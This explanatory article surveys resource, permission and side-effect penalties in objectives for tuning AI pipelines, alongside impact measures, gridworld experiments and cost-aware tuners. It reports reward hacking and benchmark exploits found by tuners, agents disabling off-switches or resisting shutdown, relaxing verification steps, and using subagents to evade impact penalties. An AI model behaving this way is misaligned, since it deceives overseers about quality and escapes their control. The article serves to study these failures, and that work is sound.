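# Cost, resource and scope penalties in the objectives used to tune AI pipelines

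## What is being tuned, and why charge it for the resources it uses?

An AI pipeline is software that combines several model calls, prompts, tools and checks to perform one task. Suppose a customer tells an online shop that a parcel has not arrived. The shop's support pipeline searches the help articles and the customer's order record, a language model drafts an answer from the results, a second model call compares the draft with the shop's refund policy, and a last step sends the reply or issues a refund. Engineers at first set all of this by hand, but increasingly they use a tuner, a procedure that tries many versions of the pipeline, scores each on a set of example support tickets and keeps the best.

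If only the score counts, a version that reads every customer's full history and calls the largest available model six times can win by a fraction of a point. One proposed remedy is to subtract a penalty from the score for each token, second of computing, tool call, permission and unwanted change to the shop's records. This is similar to impact measures, which are formulas that penalise a single agent for changing its surroundings.

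### What the tuner can change

A configuration is one complete choice of a pipeline's models, prompts, tools, permissions and order of steps. In the support service, the tuner might reword the drafting prompt, swap the model, retrieve ten articles instead of three, run the policy check twice or drop it, or give the drafting step a tool that reads payment records. *AdaptFlow* (Zhu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) combines prompt templates, tool calls, control logic and reflection routines (steps in which a model reviews earlier output). It represents each candidate as an executable program, so the number of possible candidates is very large.

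Tuners differ considerably in how much of that space they may explore. *HarnessFlow* (2026) lists systems that edit only instructions, systems that search over settings, and systems that rewrite the surrounding code, including SICA, which edits its own implementation. Much of this literature uses "harness" for the prompts, tools and code around a fixed model.

At Airbnb, Zhao, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prompts*, tuned agents for simulated retail and telecom customer service, a setting close to the support service. Their tuner searched over configurations and left the model unchanged. It could edit both the prompts and the middleware, the small pieces of code between the model and its tools. They allowed their own tuner three patterns of middleware edit: repair a malformed request silently, block it and return an error so that the model can retry, or block it until some earlier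 step has happened. On the retail tasks, the untuned agent passed all four attempts at a task 18.2% of the time, and tuning added an average of 14.9 percentage points on tasks the search had not used.

The survey *From Static Templates to Dynamic Runtime Graphs* (Yue, Bhandari and colleagues, 2026) separates the reusable design of a pipeline from the trace of a particular run, which records each action and its cost. A tuner selects designs, but tokens and seconds can be counted only in traces, so the charge on a design is an average over whichever runs were measured. Permissions are different because a pipeline can have access to payment records for a year without using it.

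### The plain objective and the penalised one

Let M(c) be the main metric for a configuration c, the measured outcome score that the tuner tries to raise. In the support service, this could be the percentage of example tickets that a grader marks as resolved. The plain objective is to find the c with the highest M(c). In a typical search, a model attempts the tasks under the current configuration, a second model reads the logs and scores and proposes edits, and the cycle repeats. At the end, the tuner returns the highest-scoring configuration it tried.

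The penalised objective subtracts a penalty term for each resource:

J(c) = M(c) − λ₁C₁(c) − λ₂C₂(c) − … − λₖCₖ(c)

Each C is a charge as some meter reads it, and each λ is a penalty weight, the number that sets how much score one unit of the charge costs. The common charges are these:

| Charge | What the meter counts | In the support service |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | Word fragments that the models read and write | Ten retrieved articles cost more than three |
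| Compute | Processor time or arithmetic operations | A large drafting model costs more per token than a small one |
| Latency | Seconds from question to answer | A second policy check delays the reply |
| Tool calls | Requests to searches, databases and other programs | Each look-up in the order record |
| Permissions | Data and actions open to the pipeline, or the excess over what the task needs | Access to payment records |
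| Side effects | Changes to the surroundings that the task did not call for | A new delivery address on an order the customer only asked about |

In an invented example of the formula, configuration A resolves 80% of tickets and uses 4,000 tokens on each, while configuration B resolves 83% and uses 20,000. B scores higher without a penalty. With a penalty weight of half a point per thousand tokens, A scores 78 and B scores 73. A scores higher whenever the weight is above about 0.19 points per thousand tokens.

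Yue and colleagues write the same trade-off with a single term, task quality minus λ times execution cost, averaged over inputs and runs. Most methods still don't charge for resources. Of the 34 representative methods in their two main comparison tables, 22 have no way of handling cost, eleven include cost in the objective, and one sets a hard budget. The twelve that handle cost deal with money, efficiency, budget or resources in general, and none of the entries mentions permissions or side effects.

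Permissions are harder to count than tokens. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026; MCP is a protocol that connects models to tools) scores every action from 0 to 1 on each of writing, executing, external reach, secrets, scope and persistence. It takes the highest score in each category during a run and penalizes only the excess over what reviewers judged sufficient for the task. Blocked attempts also count, because the scores measure what the agent requested.

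A penalty term lowers a configuration's score for every token it uses, whereas a cap sets a fixed limit that the configuration may not exceed, however well it scores. Zhao and colleagues used caps and gave a score of zero to any attempt that exceeded its limit on time, turns or tokens. Under a cap, a configuration that stays just inside the limit loses no points for the resources it uses.

### Search and reinforcement learning

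Charges can enter at two different places, and experiments on one do not settle what happens at the other.

Searching over configurations does not change the models' internal parameters. The tuner compares finished configurations and uses a penalty for resource use to choose which one to keep. The result is text and code that an engineer can read.

Reinforcement learning changes a component of the pipeline instead, usually a language model. The model attempts tasks, each attempt receives a numerical reward, and the training procedure adjusts the model's parameters to make high-reward behaviour more likely. If the reward includes a penalty for tool calls, training influences when the model decides to call a tool, and what it learns is stored in billions of parameters that nobody can read directly.

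*BayesFlow* (2026) makes the same distinction between training-free methods, which refine pipelines by repeated search, and training-based ones. Some systems have features of both. FlowReasoner, one of the methods in the survey by Yue and colleagues, uses reinforcement learning to train a controller that then composes a pipeline for each query. A cost term in the reward therefore affects the pipeline configurations only by changing what the controller learns.

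An exploit raises the main metric without improving the quality it is meant to measure, and people find it differently in a trained model than in a searched configuration. *Frontis-MA1* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on machine-learning engineering tasks in which smaller models randomly shuffled the sample submission that came with a task and handed it in. In response, a second model inspected each program before it ran and imposed a reward of −0.5 for cheating. An auditor of a trained model has to look for the exploit in each output, while in a searched configuration it may be written in a source file. Much of the evidence on penalties for tool calls and tokens comes from training, so it applies to searched pipelines by analogy.

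### Why the winning score overstates quality

The shop cares whether customers' problems get solved, but the main metric measures a proxy, perhaps the score a grading model gives the reply. For a configuration c, the metric is M(c) = Q(c) + e(c), where Q is true quality and e is measurement error. Choosing the highest M favours both high quality and large positive error, and the more configurations the tuner tries, the more likely it is to find one with a very large error. If Q and e vary independently across candidates and both follow a bell curve, then on average only a fraction Var(Q) / (Var(Q) + Var(e)) of the winner's lead over the average candidate comes from higher true quality. Actual errors can be much more extreme than a bell curve allows, and a single exploit, meaning a candidate with an enormous e and perhaps very little Q, can be enough to win the search.

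Ding, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Delta Attribution*, estimated how much of the improvement from three pipeline tuners came from extra compute and how much from benchmark-specific tricks. To measure the effect of compute, they reran the original configuration with as much compute as the tuned one used. To measure the effect of tricks, they disabled every trick that an AI auditor found and a human reviewer confirmed. In the 21 settings with a statistically significant gain, tricks accounted for 54% of the gain on average and extra compute for 14%. The 54% is a lower bound, since the audit can miss some tricks.

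Some of the tricks were blatant. In a set of 35 multiple-choice mathematics questions, 21 included the same option, saying in effect that another answer was right but a stronger result could be proven. That option was correct every time it appeared, and all three tuners found this pattern. In ALFWorld, a benchmark of simulated household chores, one configuration grew from 66 lines of code to 503 and reached 100% on the tasks used in the search without calling the language model. It relied on fixed rules about where objects such as soap and tomatoes usually are.

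Testing the winning configuration on new tasks helps show whether its gains carry over. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) tuned configurations on 45 tasks from Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, and chose among them using 10 more. On 34 unseen tasks, the results ranged from 1.4 points below the original configuration's to 1.2 points above. But this kind of test can miss a flaw that the new tasks share with the tuning tasks. One of the mathematics pipelines tuned by Ding and colleagues correctly answered all 53 held-out questions that contained the giveaway option, but only 22 of the 71 that did not.

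Tuning does achieve some gains. On SWE-bench, a benchmark of software repairs, more than half of the gain remained after the audit in all five settings where the gain was significant. In two of those settings, though, the tuned configuration did worse than the original on held-out tasks.

One reason to penalise resource use is that much of the gain from tuning can come from extra compute. In one creative-writing setting, where the score rewards a large pool of varied answers, running the original configuration more often reproduced 75% of the improvement. Without a penalty, the objective rewards a gain from extra compute as much as an equal gain from a better design. *RRSI* (2026) uses a restraint of this kind in its search over configurations, with a rule for accepting edits that holds down growth in the total resource footprint. It compares the rule to regularisation, the statistical practice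 of penalising complicated models so that they fit less noise.

### Drexler's argument

Charging for resources can save money and reduce overfitting, but a larger claim, older than today's pipelines, is that it could keep powerful systems narrow. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a technical report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Drexler (2019) argued that for bounded tasks with costs attached, more optimisation makes a system narrower and therefore less dangerous. He was responding to a common assumption in writing on AI risk, that more optimisation makes a system more capable in every direction and therefore more dangerous. He thought this assumption held for open-ended goals with weak limits on resources.

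He starts from the idea that optimising anything for a task constrains it. A race car, for example, is built for speed and cannot carry a busload of passengers. Even approximate optimisation narrows a system's structure and behaviour, which limits what else it can do.

Suppose a task's objective is bounded in space, time and scope, such as answering one ticket today from a given set of records. Effects that are remote, far in the future, or nearby but off-task then add nothing to the score, so the optimisation does not select for them. They can still happen by accident. Drexler therefore adds penalties for resource use and for unintended effects that matter to people. Stronger optimisation then tends to reduce the unwanted consequences, because each of them lowers the score.

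Drexler then turns to what is inside the system. Capabilities that the task does not use still take resources to hold or run, so an objective that penalises resource use will exclude them. If computational resources carry substantial weight, this pressure extends to the system's inputs, its model's capacity, and its machinery for inference and planning on matters outside the task. Drexler sees a particular benefit in limiting the last of these. A standard worry is that a capable system with a badly specified goal will find a perverse plan that nobody foresaw. Devising such a plan takes resources that a lean system may lack; in Drexler's phrase, optimised components will have "no spare time to daydream about world domination". The penalty could therefore block risks that the designers never thought of, which a list of forbidden actions cannot do.

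The weights in this scheme don't have to match real prices. Drexler says developers can choose them to shape the system they are building. A company that pays almost nothing for tokens could still penalize their use heavily if it wanted a pipeline with little capacity for anything except answering tickets.

He also pointed to controls at a system's boundaries. A component cannot use or pass on information it never received, however obscure its internal workings, and the same is true of a chain of cooperating components. Competition also adds pressure, because a service has to deliver within limited time and resources. He concluded that a component might still perform tasks nobody knows about, but that those tasks will not both use a lot of resources and be irrelevant to what its users want.

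Drexler gives no formula, but the notation above captures the core of the argument. Let some feature of a configuration add ΔM to the main metric and ΔC to a measured charge. Removing the feature raises the penalised score exactly when

λΔC > ΔM

Say the support pipeline loads each customer's browsing history into the drafting prompt, at 2,000 tokens a ticket, and this resolves no additional tickets. Then ΔM is zero and ΔC is positive, and any positive weight favours the version without it. A tuner that searches well enough to try that version will keep it. The inequality also shows what the argument needs:

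1. The unwanted capacity costs something. Browsing history in a prompt does. A database password that lies unused in a settings file consumes no tokens and no time, so only a charge on permissions would touch it.
2. The meter records the cost. If the pipeline hands work to another department's server and the meter reads only its own, ΔC is zero in the objective whatever the real bill.
3. The capacity does not pay for itself. Extra compute quite often raises the main metric, as the creative-writing result shows, and a feature that earns more score than it costs will stay. Access that helps with one ticket in fifty may stay too, if the weight is low.

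The third premise depends on the task being bounded. If the main metric were the shop's total revenue with no end date, more data and more reach might remain worth acquiring almost indefinitely.

Drexler did not offer any of this as a guarantee. He warned that systems built from well-behaved components can misbehave in unexpected ways, and that people with bad aims can also use strong optimisation. He wrote that he was not claiming any one of the control measures he listed was necessary or sufficient. His report is also about developing AI systems in general, so applying his argument to the permissions of a searched pipeline extends it.

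### The rival prediction

The opposing view is that resource penalties will steer the tuner toward exploits that use few resources, since doing a task properly usually takes work and faking it may take hardly any. The ALFWorld configuration that made no model calls had a perfect score on its search tasks and used no language-model tokens, so no token penalty could have counted against it. The tuner in that experiment maximised only the score, so the case shows that a search can find such exploits but not whether penalties make them more common.

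The invented support pipelines show how a charge could favor an exploit. Add a configuration X, which sends every customer a stock apology, promises that a colleague will follow up, and marks the ticket as resolved. Suppose the grader accepts 79% of these replies, and each uses 200 tokens. Under the plain objective, X scores 79 and loses to both A, at 80, and B, at 83. With the charge of half a point per thousand tokens, X scores 78.9, ahead of A at 78 and B at 73. A lower charge, between about 0.19 and 0.26 points per thousand tokens, would have let A win. An exploit that used more tokens than honest work would fare worse under the charge, so the prediction that a charge favors exploits depends on exploits using fewer tokens.

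*Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) warns that in an evolutionary search, a single candidate with a score inflated by cheating can dominate the choice of parents for the next round, spreading its exploit through the population. The system it describes uses a separate agent to inspect each candidate's code and prevents candidates that cheat from becoming parents.

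The charge may also remove safeguards. *Harmony Harness* (Yu, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026), which tunes coding agents for both working code and security, points out that a configuration can raise its pass rate by relaxing a verification step. With a charge, cutting such a step also improves the score by saving resources. If the example tickets include no fraudulent refund claims, the policy check uses tokens on every ticket without improving the main metric, so λΔC exceeds ΔM, and the charge meant to remove the browsing history also removes the policy check.

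## How do impact measures work, and how far does the analogy reach?

A penalty on token use is the same per token whether a step is wasteful or protective. Impact measures instead penalize an agent for how far its actions change the world, regardless of how much it consumes. Researchers developed them for reinforcement learning, where a designer can describe the task but can't list everything the agent should leave alone. Drexler cited earlier work of this kind on reduced-impact AI.

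### The common form

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, wrote such penalties in a general form. At each step the agent receives

r(s, a) − λ · d(s′; b)

Here r is the task reward for taking action a in state s, and s′ is the state that follows. The baseline b is a comparison state, such as the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing. The deviation d measures how far s′ is from b, and λ is the penalty weight.

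Because the impact penalty is weighted by λ, an agent can still make intended changes. One agent might save a moment crossing a room by breaking a vase, while another has to break eggs to make an omelette. With a moderate λ, the penalty outweighs the moment saved but not the reward for the omelette. A hard rule against irreversible changes would forbid breaking either the vase or the eggs.

This closely resembles the penalised objective for pipelines, M(c) − λC(c), except that d is measured from a baseline somebody has to choose, whereas a token count starts from zero.

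### Two measures of deviation

One simple measure is whether the agent could still get back to the baseline. Let R(x; y) be the reachability of state y from state x. It equals 1 if x and y are the same state, is multiplied by a discount factor for each step on the best route, and is 0 if no route exists. An unreachability penalty is then 1 − R(s′; b). This penalty is flawed because any irreversible act incurs the maximum, so an agent that has broken one vase gets no further penalty for breaking another ninety-nine.

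Relative reachability, the measure that Krakovna's team proposed, averages the loss of access over all states:

d(s′; b) = (1/|S|) Σₛ max(R(b; s) − R(s′; s), 0)

S is the set of all states, and each term is positive only if state s has become harder to reach than it was from the baseline.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replaced states with goals. In their method, attainable utility preservation, the designer supplies some auxiliary reward functions, which may have nothing to do with the task. Qᵢ(s, a) is the most reward of type i that the agent could go on to collect after taking action a. The agent then receives

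R(s, a) − λ · Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

where ∅ is the action of doing nothing and the denominator puts the penalty on a common scale. The auxiliary goals can even be random. The hope is that the abilities to pursue different goals rise and fall together, so that an agent which preserves a few arbitrary ones will usually preserve its ability to do what the designer really wanted.

The penalty counts gains in ability as much as losses. An agent can pursue almost nothing once it is switched off, so avoiding shutdown raises its attainable utility. A penalty on losses alone would not penalize that increase.

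A hypothetical corridor of four cells shows how the measures differ. The agent starts in cell 1, with a crate in cell 2 and a wall at the far end. It can walk and push but can't pull. The agent and crate can be arranged in six ways, all reachable from the start.

1. One push moves the agent to cell 2 and the crate to cell 3. The starting arrangement is gone for good and the other five remain. If any number of moves is allowed, relative reachability is 1/6.
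2. A second push puts the crate against the wall. Only the three arrangements with the crate in cell 4 remain, so relative reachability is 3/6.
3. Unreachability is 1 in both cases, since the agent can't restore the start in either.

Suppose the agent earns 10 points for stopping after one push and 11 for stopping after two, and the penalty is subtracted once at the end with a weight of 6. Relative reachability leaves scores of 9 and 8, so the agent stops after one push. Unreachability leaves 4 and 5, so the agent pushes twice and wedges the crate against the wall.

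An attainable utility measure could use two auxiliary goals, getting the crate into cell 3 and standing in cell 3. Each goal is worth one point, multiplied by 0.9 for every step needed to reach it. The crate goal is worth 0.9 at the start, 1 after one push and 0 after two. The standing goal is worth 0.81, 0.9 and 1 at the same points. The average absolute change from the start, before any scaling, is 0.095 after one push and 0.545 after two. Part of the 0.545 comes from the standing goal, which became easier to reach.

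### What the gridworlds showed

Both teams tested their penalties on single agents in gridworlds, which are small maps of square cells, and neither searched over pipeline configurations. Krakovna's team trained agents by reinforcement learning with three baselines: the starting state, the state the world would be in if the agent had never acted (inaction), and the state it would be in if the agent had skipped only its latest action (stepwise inaction). A hidden performance measure gave 1 for the desired behaviour and 0 for the undesired one, and the team averaged the scores over 20 runs.

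In the Sushi map, a conveyor belt carries a dish to a hungry person while the agent walks to a goal. The agent can reach the goal just as quickly whether or not it knocks the dish off the belt. Without a penalty, the agent scored 0.8. With the starting-state baseline, it scored 0 under both the relative reachability and attainable utility penalties, because eating the dish is irreversible and the agent removed it to prevent that. This failure is called interference. With either inaction baseline, the agents scored close to 1.

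The Vase map rewards the agent for lifting a vase off a belt before it falls. The agent scored 0.98 without a penalty and 0 with the discounted form of relative reachability under the inaction baseline. The vase would have broken if the agent had never acted, so this baseline counts a rescued vase as a lasting deviation. The agent collected its reward and then put the vase back on the belt. This behavior, called offsetting, did not occur with stepwise inaction, which penalizes each change only once.

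In the Box map, taking the short route to the goal pushes a box into a corner. Agents with no penalty scored 0, and so did agents with the unreachability penalty under every baseline. Agents with the relative reachability or attainable utility penalty scored close to 1.

Krakovna and colleagues chose the weight using information that a real designer would not have. For each penalty on each map, they tried eight values from 0.1 to 300 and kept the one with the best hidden performance. The scores show that a suitable weight existed, but not that anyone could have found it without that information.

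Turner and colleagues tested agents on five maps, giving 1 point for completing the task and subtracting 2 for causing a side effect. The side effects were wedging a crate in a corner, bumping into a person, disabling an off-switch, rescuing a vase and then putting it back, and blocking a pallet on its way to someone. An agent with the full method, a perfect model of the map and nine steps of foresight got the best outcome on all five. Each variant with one part changed failed on at least one map. The version that measured change from the starting state blocked the pallet, the version that measured change from inaction put the vase back, and the version that penalised only losses disabled the off-switch. A version that learned without a model of the map also disabled the switch, because it missed the delayed effect.

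Relative reachability failed the off-switch and vase tests when it used its original inaction baseline and penalized only losses. Turner's team expected it to pass all five tests if it used their baseline and penalized gains as well. The comparison is therefore better evidence about those two choices than about whether to count states or goals.

### A larger test

These methods relied on tables covering every state, which is possible only on tiny maps. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced a much larger environment built on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells live or die according to their neighbours and a small disturbance can spread. The paper warned that impact measures needed further research before anyone could use them in large, changing environments.

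Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, tested attainable utility there with a single auxiliary goal. In the standard set-up, the agent first acted at random for 100,000 steps. They used its observations to train a network that compresses each view into one number, which became the auxiliary reward. The agent then spent a million steps learning to increase this reward, and 3.9 million learning the real task under a penalty whose weight rose from 0.001 to 0.1.

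The tasks rewarded building grey patterns or removing red cells and ignored the fragile green patterns nearby. The side-effect score measured how far the green patterns ended up from where they would have been without the agent. The comparison is with the same learning algorithm and no penalty:

| Task | Side effects, as a share of those without a penalty | Task reward |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, few green cells | 28% | Higher |
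| Build patterns, more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About equal |
| Build patterns amid random growth | 39% | 11% higher |

A cruder penalty, which penalized every cell that differed from its starting state, did better on side effects in the second and third tasks but earned less reward. In the random-growth task, it usually earned no reward. Counting changes works reasonably well when the agent causes all of them, but a busy shop is closer to the random-growth task.

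The method reduced side effects on every task, but by an unpredictable amount. It was also sensitive to its settings. At a final weight of 0.5 the agent became more cautious, and at higher weights it stopped moving. Using four or eight auxiliary goals made the results worse, which Turner and colleagues had not expected. The figures in the table come from the maps the agents trained on, but the penalty also reduced side effects in a separate test that used a new map for every episode.

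### Known failures and the replies to them

Stepwise inaction prevented both interference and offsetting in the gridworlds. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) pointed out that some offsetting is desirable. Suppose an agent opens the front door to go shopping, and the wind will knock over a vase if the door stays open. Under stepwise inaction, the agent is penalized for the vase when it opens the door and gets no credit for closing it.

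Krakovna and others later proposed allowing all offsetting and continuing to reward the agent while the task stays done. Lindner and colleagues had three objections. A reward large enough to stop the agent undoing its task might also make it ignore side effects. Many tasks have no finished state to reward. And an agent that keeps receiving reward after it finishes has a reason to resist being switched off. They suggested using a causal graph instead. The agent would have to leave alone whatever the completed task brings about, such as the vase being safe, but could undo anything else it had done. They had no version of this for tasks without a clear goal state.

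Doing nothing is not always safe. A car on a winding road will crash if its driver does nothing, so under a stepwise inaction baseline, an agent driving the car is not penalized for spilling coffee, because the crash would have spilled it anyway. An expert could write a safe default policy for each task, but Lindner's team considered this slow and sometimes impossible, and called the general problem open.

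Measuring an action's delayed effects requires simulating what happens after it. Turner's planners simulated the agent doing nothing after the action under test. This makes a jump look very harmful, because the simulated agent never prepares to land. Lindner's team recommended simulating what the agent would actually do.

A measure of how much has changed also doesn't capture whether the change is good or bad. In one of their examples, an agent runs a chemical plant and is penalized for the mass of waste it releases. It may choose a reaction that produces a little toxic waste over one that produces a lot of harmless waste. No penalty weight fixes this, because a high weight shuts down the plant and a low one risks releasing toxic waste.

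The penalty's weight, λ, is difficult to set even when the measure is sound. In the gridworlds of Turner and colleagues, reaching the goal ends the episode, after which the agent can pursue none of its auxiliary goals. The scaled penalty for finishing is therefore 1, so the agent receives 1 − λ for reaching the goal and never finishes if λ is above 1. A common approach is to start with a high weight and lower it until the agent does something useful. But the useful range can be so narrow that a single reduction takes the agent from inaction to harm. Lindner's team thought this especially likely in chaotic environments, where even ordinary movements have large effects. They suggested comparing the probabilities of outcomes with and without the agent's actions, rather than comparing one history with another, but knew of no working method that did so.

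### Acting through someone else

*Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) reviews a loophole that Stuart Armstrong described. Attainable utility and relative reachability both measure what the agent itself can do. If gaining ability is penalized, the agent can build a second agent that it does not control and let that one gain the ability, and the first agent's scores hardly change. Persuading a person to act for it would work the same way.

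A penalty on losses alone avoids this loophole, but it lets the agent gain power directly, and a powerful enough agent could do great damage while keeping all its own options open. The penalty also failed the off-switch test.

The alternative is to measure the world instead of the agent. Armstrong and Levinstein proposed describing the world by billions of coarse features, such as the air pressure in Dhaka or the closing price of the Shanghai stock exchange, and penalising deviations in those features, whoever caused them. Naiff and Goel note that this makes subagents irrelevant, but someone then has to decide which features matter to people.

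### What would "doing nothing" mean for a pipeline?

The shop's support pipeline has at least three possible baselines. The first is no pipeline. Without one, a customer whose parcel is lost would get no reply and no refund, so every correct refund counts as impact. If the impact penalty has a large enough weight, the tuner might select a configuration that issues refunds and later reverses them, much as the gridworld agent put back the vase.

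The second baseline is the previous version of the pipeline. Refunds that the old version would also have issued incur no penalty, which seems right, but neither does any excess access that the old version already had. Suppose each month's tuning adds access to one more database, with a penalty of one unit per added database. No candidate's penalty exceeds one unit when it is compared with the previous month's version, yet after a year the pipeline can read twelve extra databases. If the baseline were the original version, the last candidate would be penalized for all twelve. But a fixed baseline goes out of date, so if the shop adopts a more generous refund policy, the pipeline is penalized for following it.

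The third possibility is a human clerk doing the same job, which is probably closest to what the owner wants. But the shop would need a record of what clerks do with comparable tickets, and clerks often have broader access than they need.

An impact measure also has to set the period over which it counts effects. A trial run takes perhaps a minute, usually on a copy of the records, but a wrong delivery address does no harm until the next order ships. Turner's planners had a perfect model of a tiny map, whereas nobody has a perfect model of the shop's customers. The tuner has no reason to avoid effects that appear after the counting stops.

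An impact measure penalizes an agent for each action, whereas a tuner averages the penalty over runs. A mistake with a penalty of 100 units that happens once in a thousand tickets adds only 0.1 to the average, and it probably won't appear in a trial on fifty tickets.

Armstrong's loophole returns when an agent can start other agents. The token meter will count tokens used by a second agent that the drafting step starts through the shop's own model account, but it may miss a job scheduled for midnight or an agent on a supplier's server. Comparing the shop's records before and after would catch changes made by any of them, but it would miss an agent that copied the customer list, because copying doesn't change the records.

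### Expense and power

The most serious problem with the analogy is that the two penalties measure different things. A penalty based on the token bill measures expense, while one based on attainable utility measures a change in what an agent could do, whether or not the agent ever does it.

Suppose a configuration issues a ten-token command that creates a permanent administrator key for the shop's systems. At half a point per thousand tokens, the penalty is 0.005 points. Another configuration reads 20,000 tokens of help articles on each ticket. Its penalty is 10 points, two thousand times as large, even though reading the articles gives it no new powers.

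Attainable utility would reverse that order. Suppose the two auxiliary goals are refunding any order at will and exporting the customer list, and that having the key raises the pipeline's chance of achieving each from 0 to 0.9. The average change is then 0.9, even if the pipeline never uses the key. Reading the articles changes neither chance.

The two penalties sometimes overlap. If the pipeline has a fixed monthly allowance, spending half of it reduces what the pipeline can do for the rest of the month, and an attainable utility penalty would count that. Large amounts of compute can also be a source of power. But the price of an action is a poor guide to the power it confers, since credentials, for example, can cost little and still give the pipeline a lot of power.

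Drexler's argument does not cover the key, for the same reason it does not cover the unused database password. The results from gridworlds and SafeLife do not support using token penalties to limit power, because those experiments did not penalize consumption. A penalty on permissions is more similar to the penalties they used.

Token penalties have a natural baseline of zero, so nobody has to estimate what would have happened otherwise, and the choice of baseline does not cause interference or offsetting. Setting the weight is still a problem, because a high enough penalty favours a pipeline that does nothing.

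To apply attainable utility to a pipeline, a tuner could give each candidate configuration a set of goals that nobody wants it to pursue, run it on a copy of the shop's systems, and measure how often it succeeds. That would multiply the cost of the search. The results could also mislead, because a model that refuses to export the customer list would score well even if its configuration included the credentials to do so, and someone could later replace it with a model that might comply.

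### Attempts with language-model agents

Since 2025, there have been few attempts to apply impact measures to language-model agents. The most direct is by Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*. A main model gives each possible action a utility score U, and several weaker models, the overseers, score it too. The system picks the action with the highest value of

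U(s, a) − λ Σᵢ |qᵢ(s, a) − qᵢ(s, a₀)|

where qᵢ is an overseer's score and a₀ is a cautious baseline action. This keeps the shape of attainable utility preservation but replaces the Q-values with any scores an overseer can give.

During use, the weight λ changes after each step by η(ℓ − α), where ℓ is the harm observed, α is the rate of harm the user will accept, and η sets the size of the adjustment. With η at 0.1 and α at 0.10, a violation (ℓ = 1) raises λ by 0.09 and a clean step (ℓ = 0) lowers it by 0.01. Overman and Bayati proved that the average harm will settle at or below α, provided that the baseline action is harmless and that a large enough weight always leads to that action.

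They tested the method on MACHIAVELLI, a set of text adventure games that present ethical choices. The games have no "do nothing" option, so the baseline was whichever action had the fewest violations according to a model. In one game, over ten runs of 100 steps, the agent without a penalty had a violation rate of 21.5% and earned a reward of 54.0. With a target rate of 10%, the figures were 10.9% and 49.0. With a target of 5%, they were 6.2% and 39.5, not far above the 35.0 it earned by always choosing the baseline. In a second test, with a coding agent under hostile instructions, the method also kept bad outcomes close to the target rate.

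This is a promising way to set the weight, but it needs someone to observe the harm after each step. Overman and Bayati also say it is poorly suited to very rare catastrophes. The overseers in the games scored qualities such as honesty and fairness, so the penalty no longer measured what the agent would be able to do later. The method also chooses among actions while the agent is running, rather than training a model or searching over configurations.

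Other recent work borrows parts of the idea. *POLAR* (2026) scores tool calls by how far a later call can undo or compensate for them, and gives effects outside the system a score of zero. *Revisable by Design* (2026) sorts actions in a similar way and shows that once an agent has taken an action it can only compensate for, better planning cannot avoid the cost. Both approaches are close to reachability. *ClashBench* (2026), which cites the impact-measure literature, tests whether agents complete their tasks by interfering with other useful work on the same machine.

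*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) avoids choosing a counterfactual baseline by judging actions against what the user authorised. In 15.2% of 2,211 runs on email, calendar and ticket tasks, the agent caused an unauthorised side effect. For the shop, what the user authorised may be easier to write down than what would have happened without the pipeline.

*Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) comes closer to measuring power. Empowerment is how much control an agent's actions give it over future states. The method estimates this from records of what agents did, without reference to a particular goal. It is an evaluation rather than a penalty, and its suggested uses include safety monitoring.

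## How are costs written into a tuning objective, and how large must the weight be?

A tuner's objective commonly accounts for a cost in money or tokens in one of three ways. The first is the penalised objective already described, also called a weighted sum. The second is a Pareto search, which treats cost and quality as separate goals and returns the Pareto front, the configurations that no other configuration beats on one goal without doing worse on the other. The third is a cap on cost. Given the same candidates, the three methods can select different pipelines. They also differ in whether a high enough score can make up for a forbidden action.

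### Subtracting the cost

*Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026) presents a tuner called OneFlow, which looks for the pipeline W with the highest value of

αP(W) − βC(W)

P is performance on the task, C is the cost of running the pipeline, in dollars or tokens, and α and β are fixed weights. Dividing the expression by α does not change which pipeline ranks first, so the final choice depends only on the ratio β/α, which is the penalty weight λ.

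OneFlow searches over configurations and leaves the models unchanged. It works as follows:

1. It starts with a single model call that answers each question directly, and measures the accuracy and cost of this pipeline on a fifth of the benchmark's questions.
2. In each round, it makes a shortlist of the starting pipeline and the three others with the highest αP − βC so far. It draws one of these at random, with better odds for higher scores.
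3. A language model, the designer, reads that pipeline's code and the questions it got wrong, and proposes a change to improve accuracy.
4. A second language model, the reviewer, sees what the shortlisted pipelines cost and how well they did. It revises the proposal to make it cheaper while keeping the designer's idea.
5. OneFlow runs the revised pipeline on the same questions and records its accuracy, cost and failures. It also notes whether the change helped, so that the designer does not propose it again.
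6. After 20 rounds, it returns the pipeline with the highest αP − βC.

The main comparison is with AFlow, an earlier tuner that searches for accuracy alone. Both tuners built pipelines that ran on GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024. The costs are for one pass through each benchmark's test questions:

| Benchmark | Score, AFlow | Score, OneFlow | Cost, AFlow | Cost, OneFlow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
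| HumanEval (code) | 90.1 | 91.6 | $0.198 | $0.026 |
| MBPP (code) | 78.8 | 81.1 | $0.393 | $0.070 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 93.6 | 93.0 | $1.134 | $0.623 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 55.6 | 53.4 | $2.343 | $0.819 |
| HotpotQA (questions on several texts) | 72.1 | 73.5 | $1.438 | $0.278 |
| DROP (reading and arithmetic) | 83.1 | 81.1 | $0.771 | $0.322 |

OneFlow's pipelines scored higher than AFlow's on three benchmarks and lower on three, and AFlow's cost 1.8 to 7.6 times as much to run. With a different model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, OneFlow's pipelines scored higher on all six benchmarks but cost more on two, HumanEval ($0.25 against $0.20) and MATH ($4.33 against $3.55).

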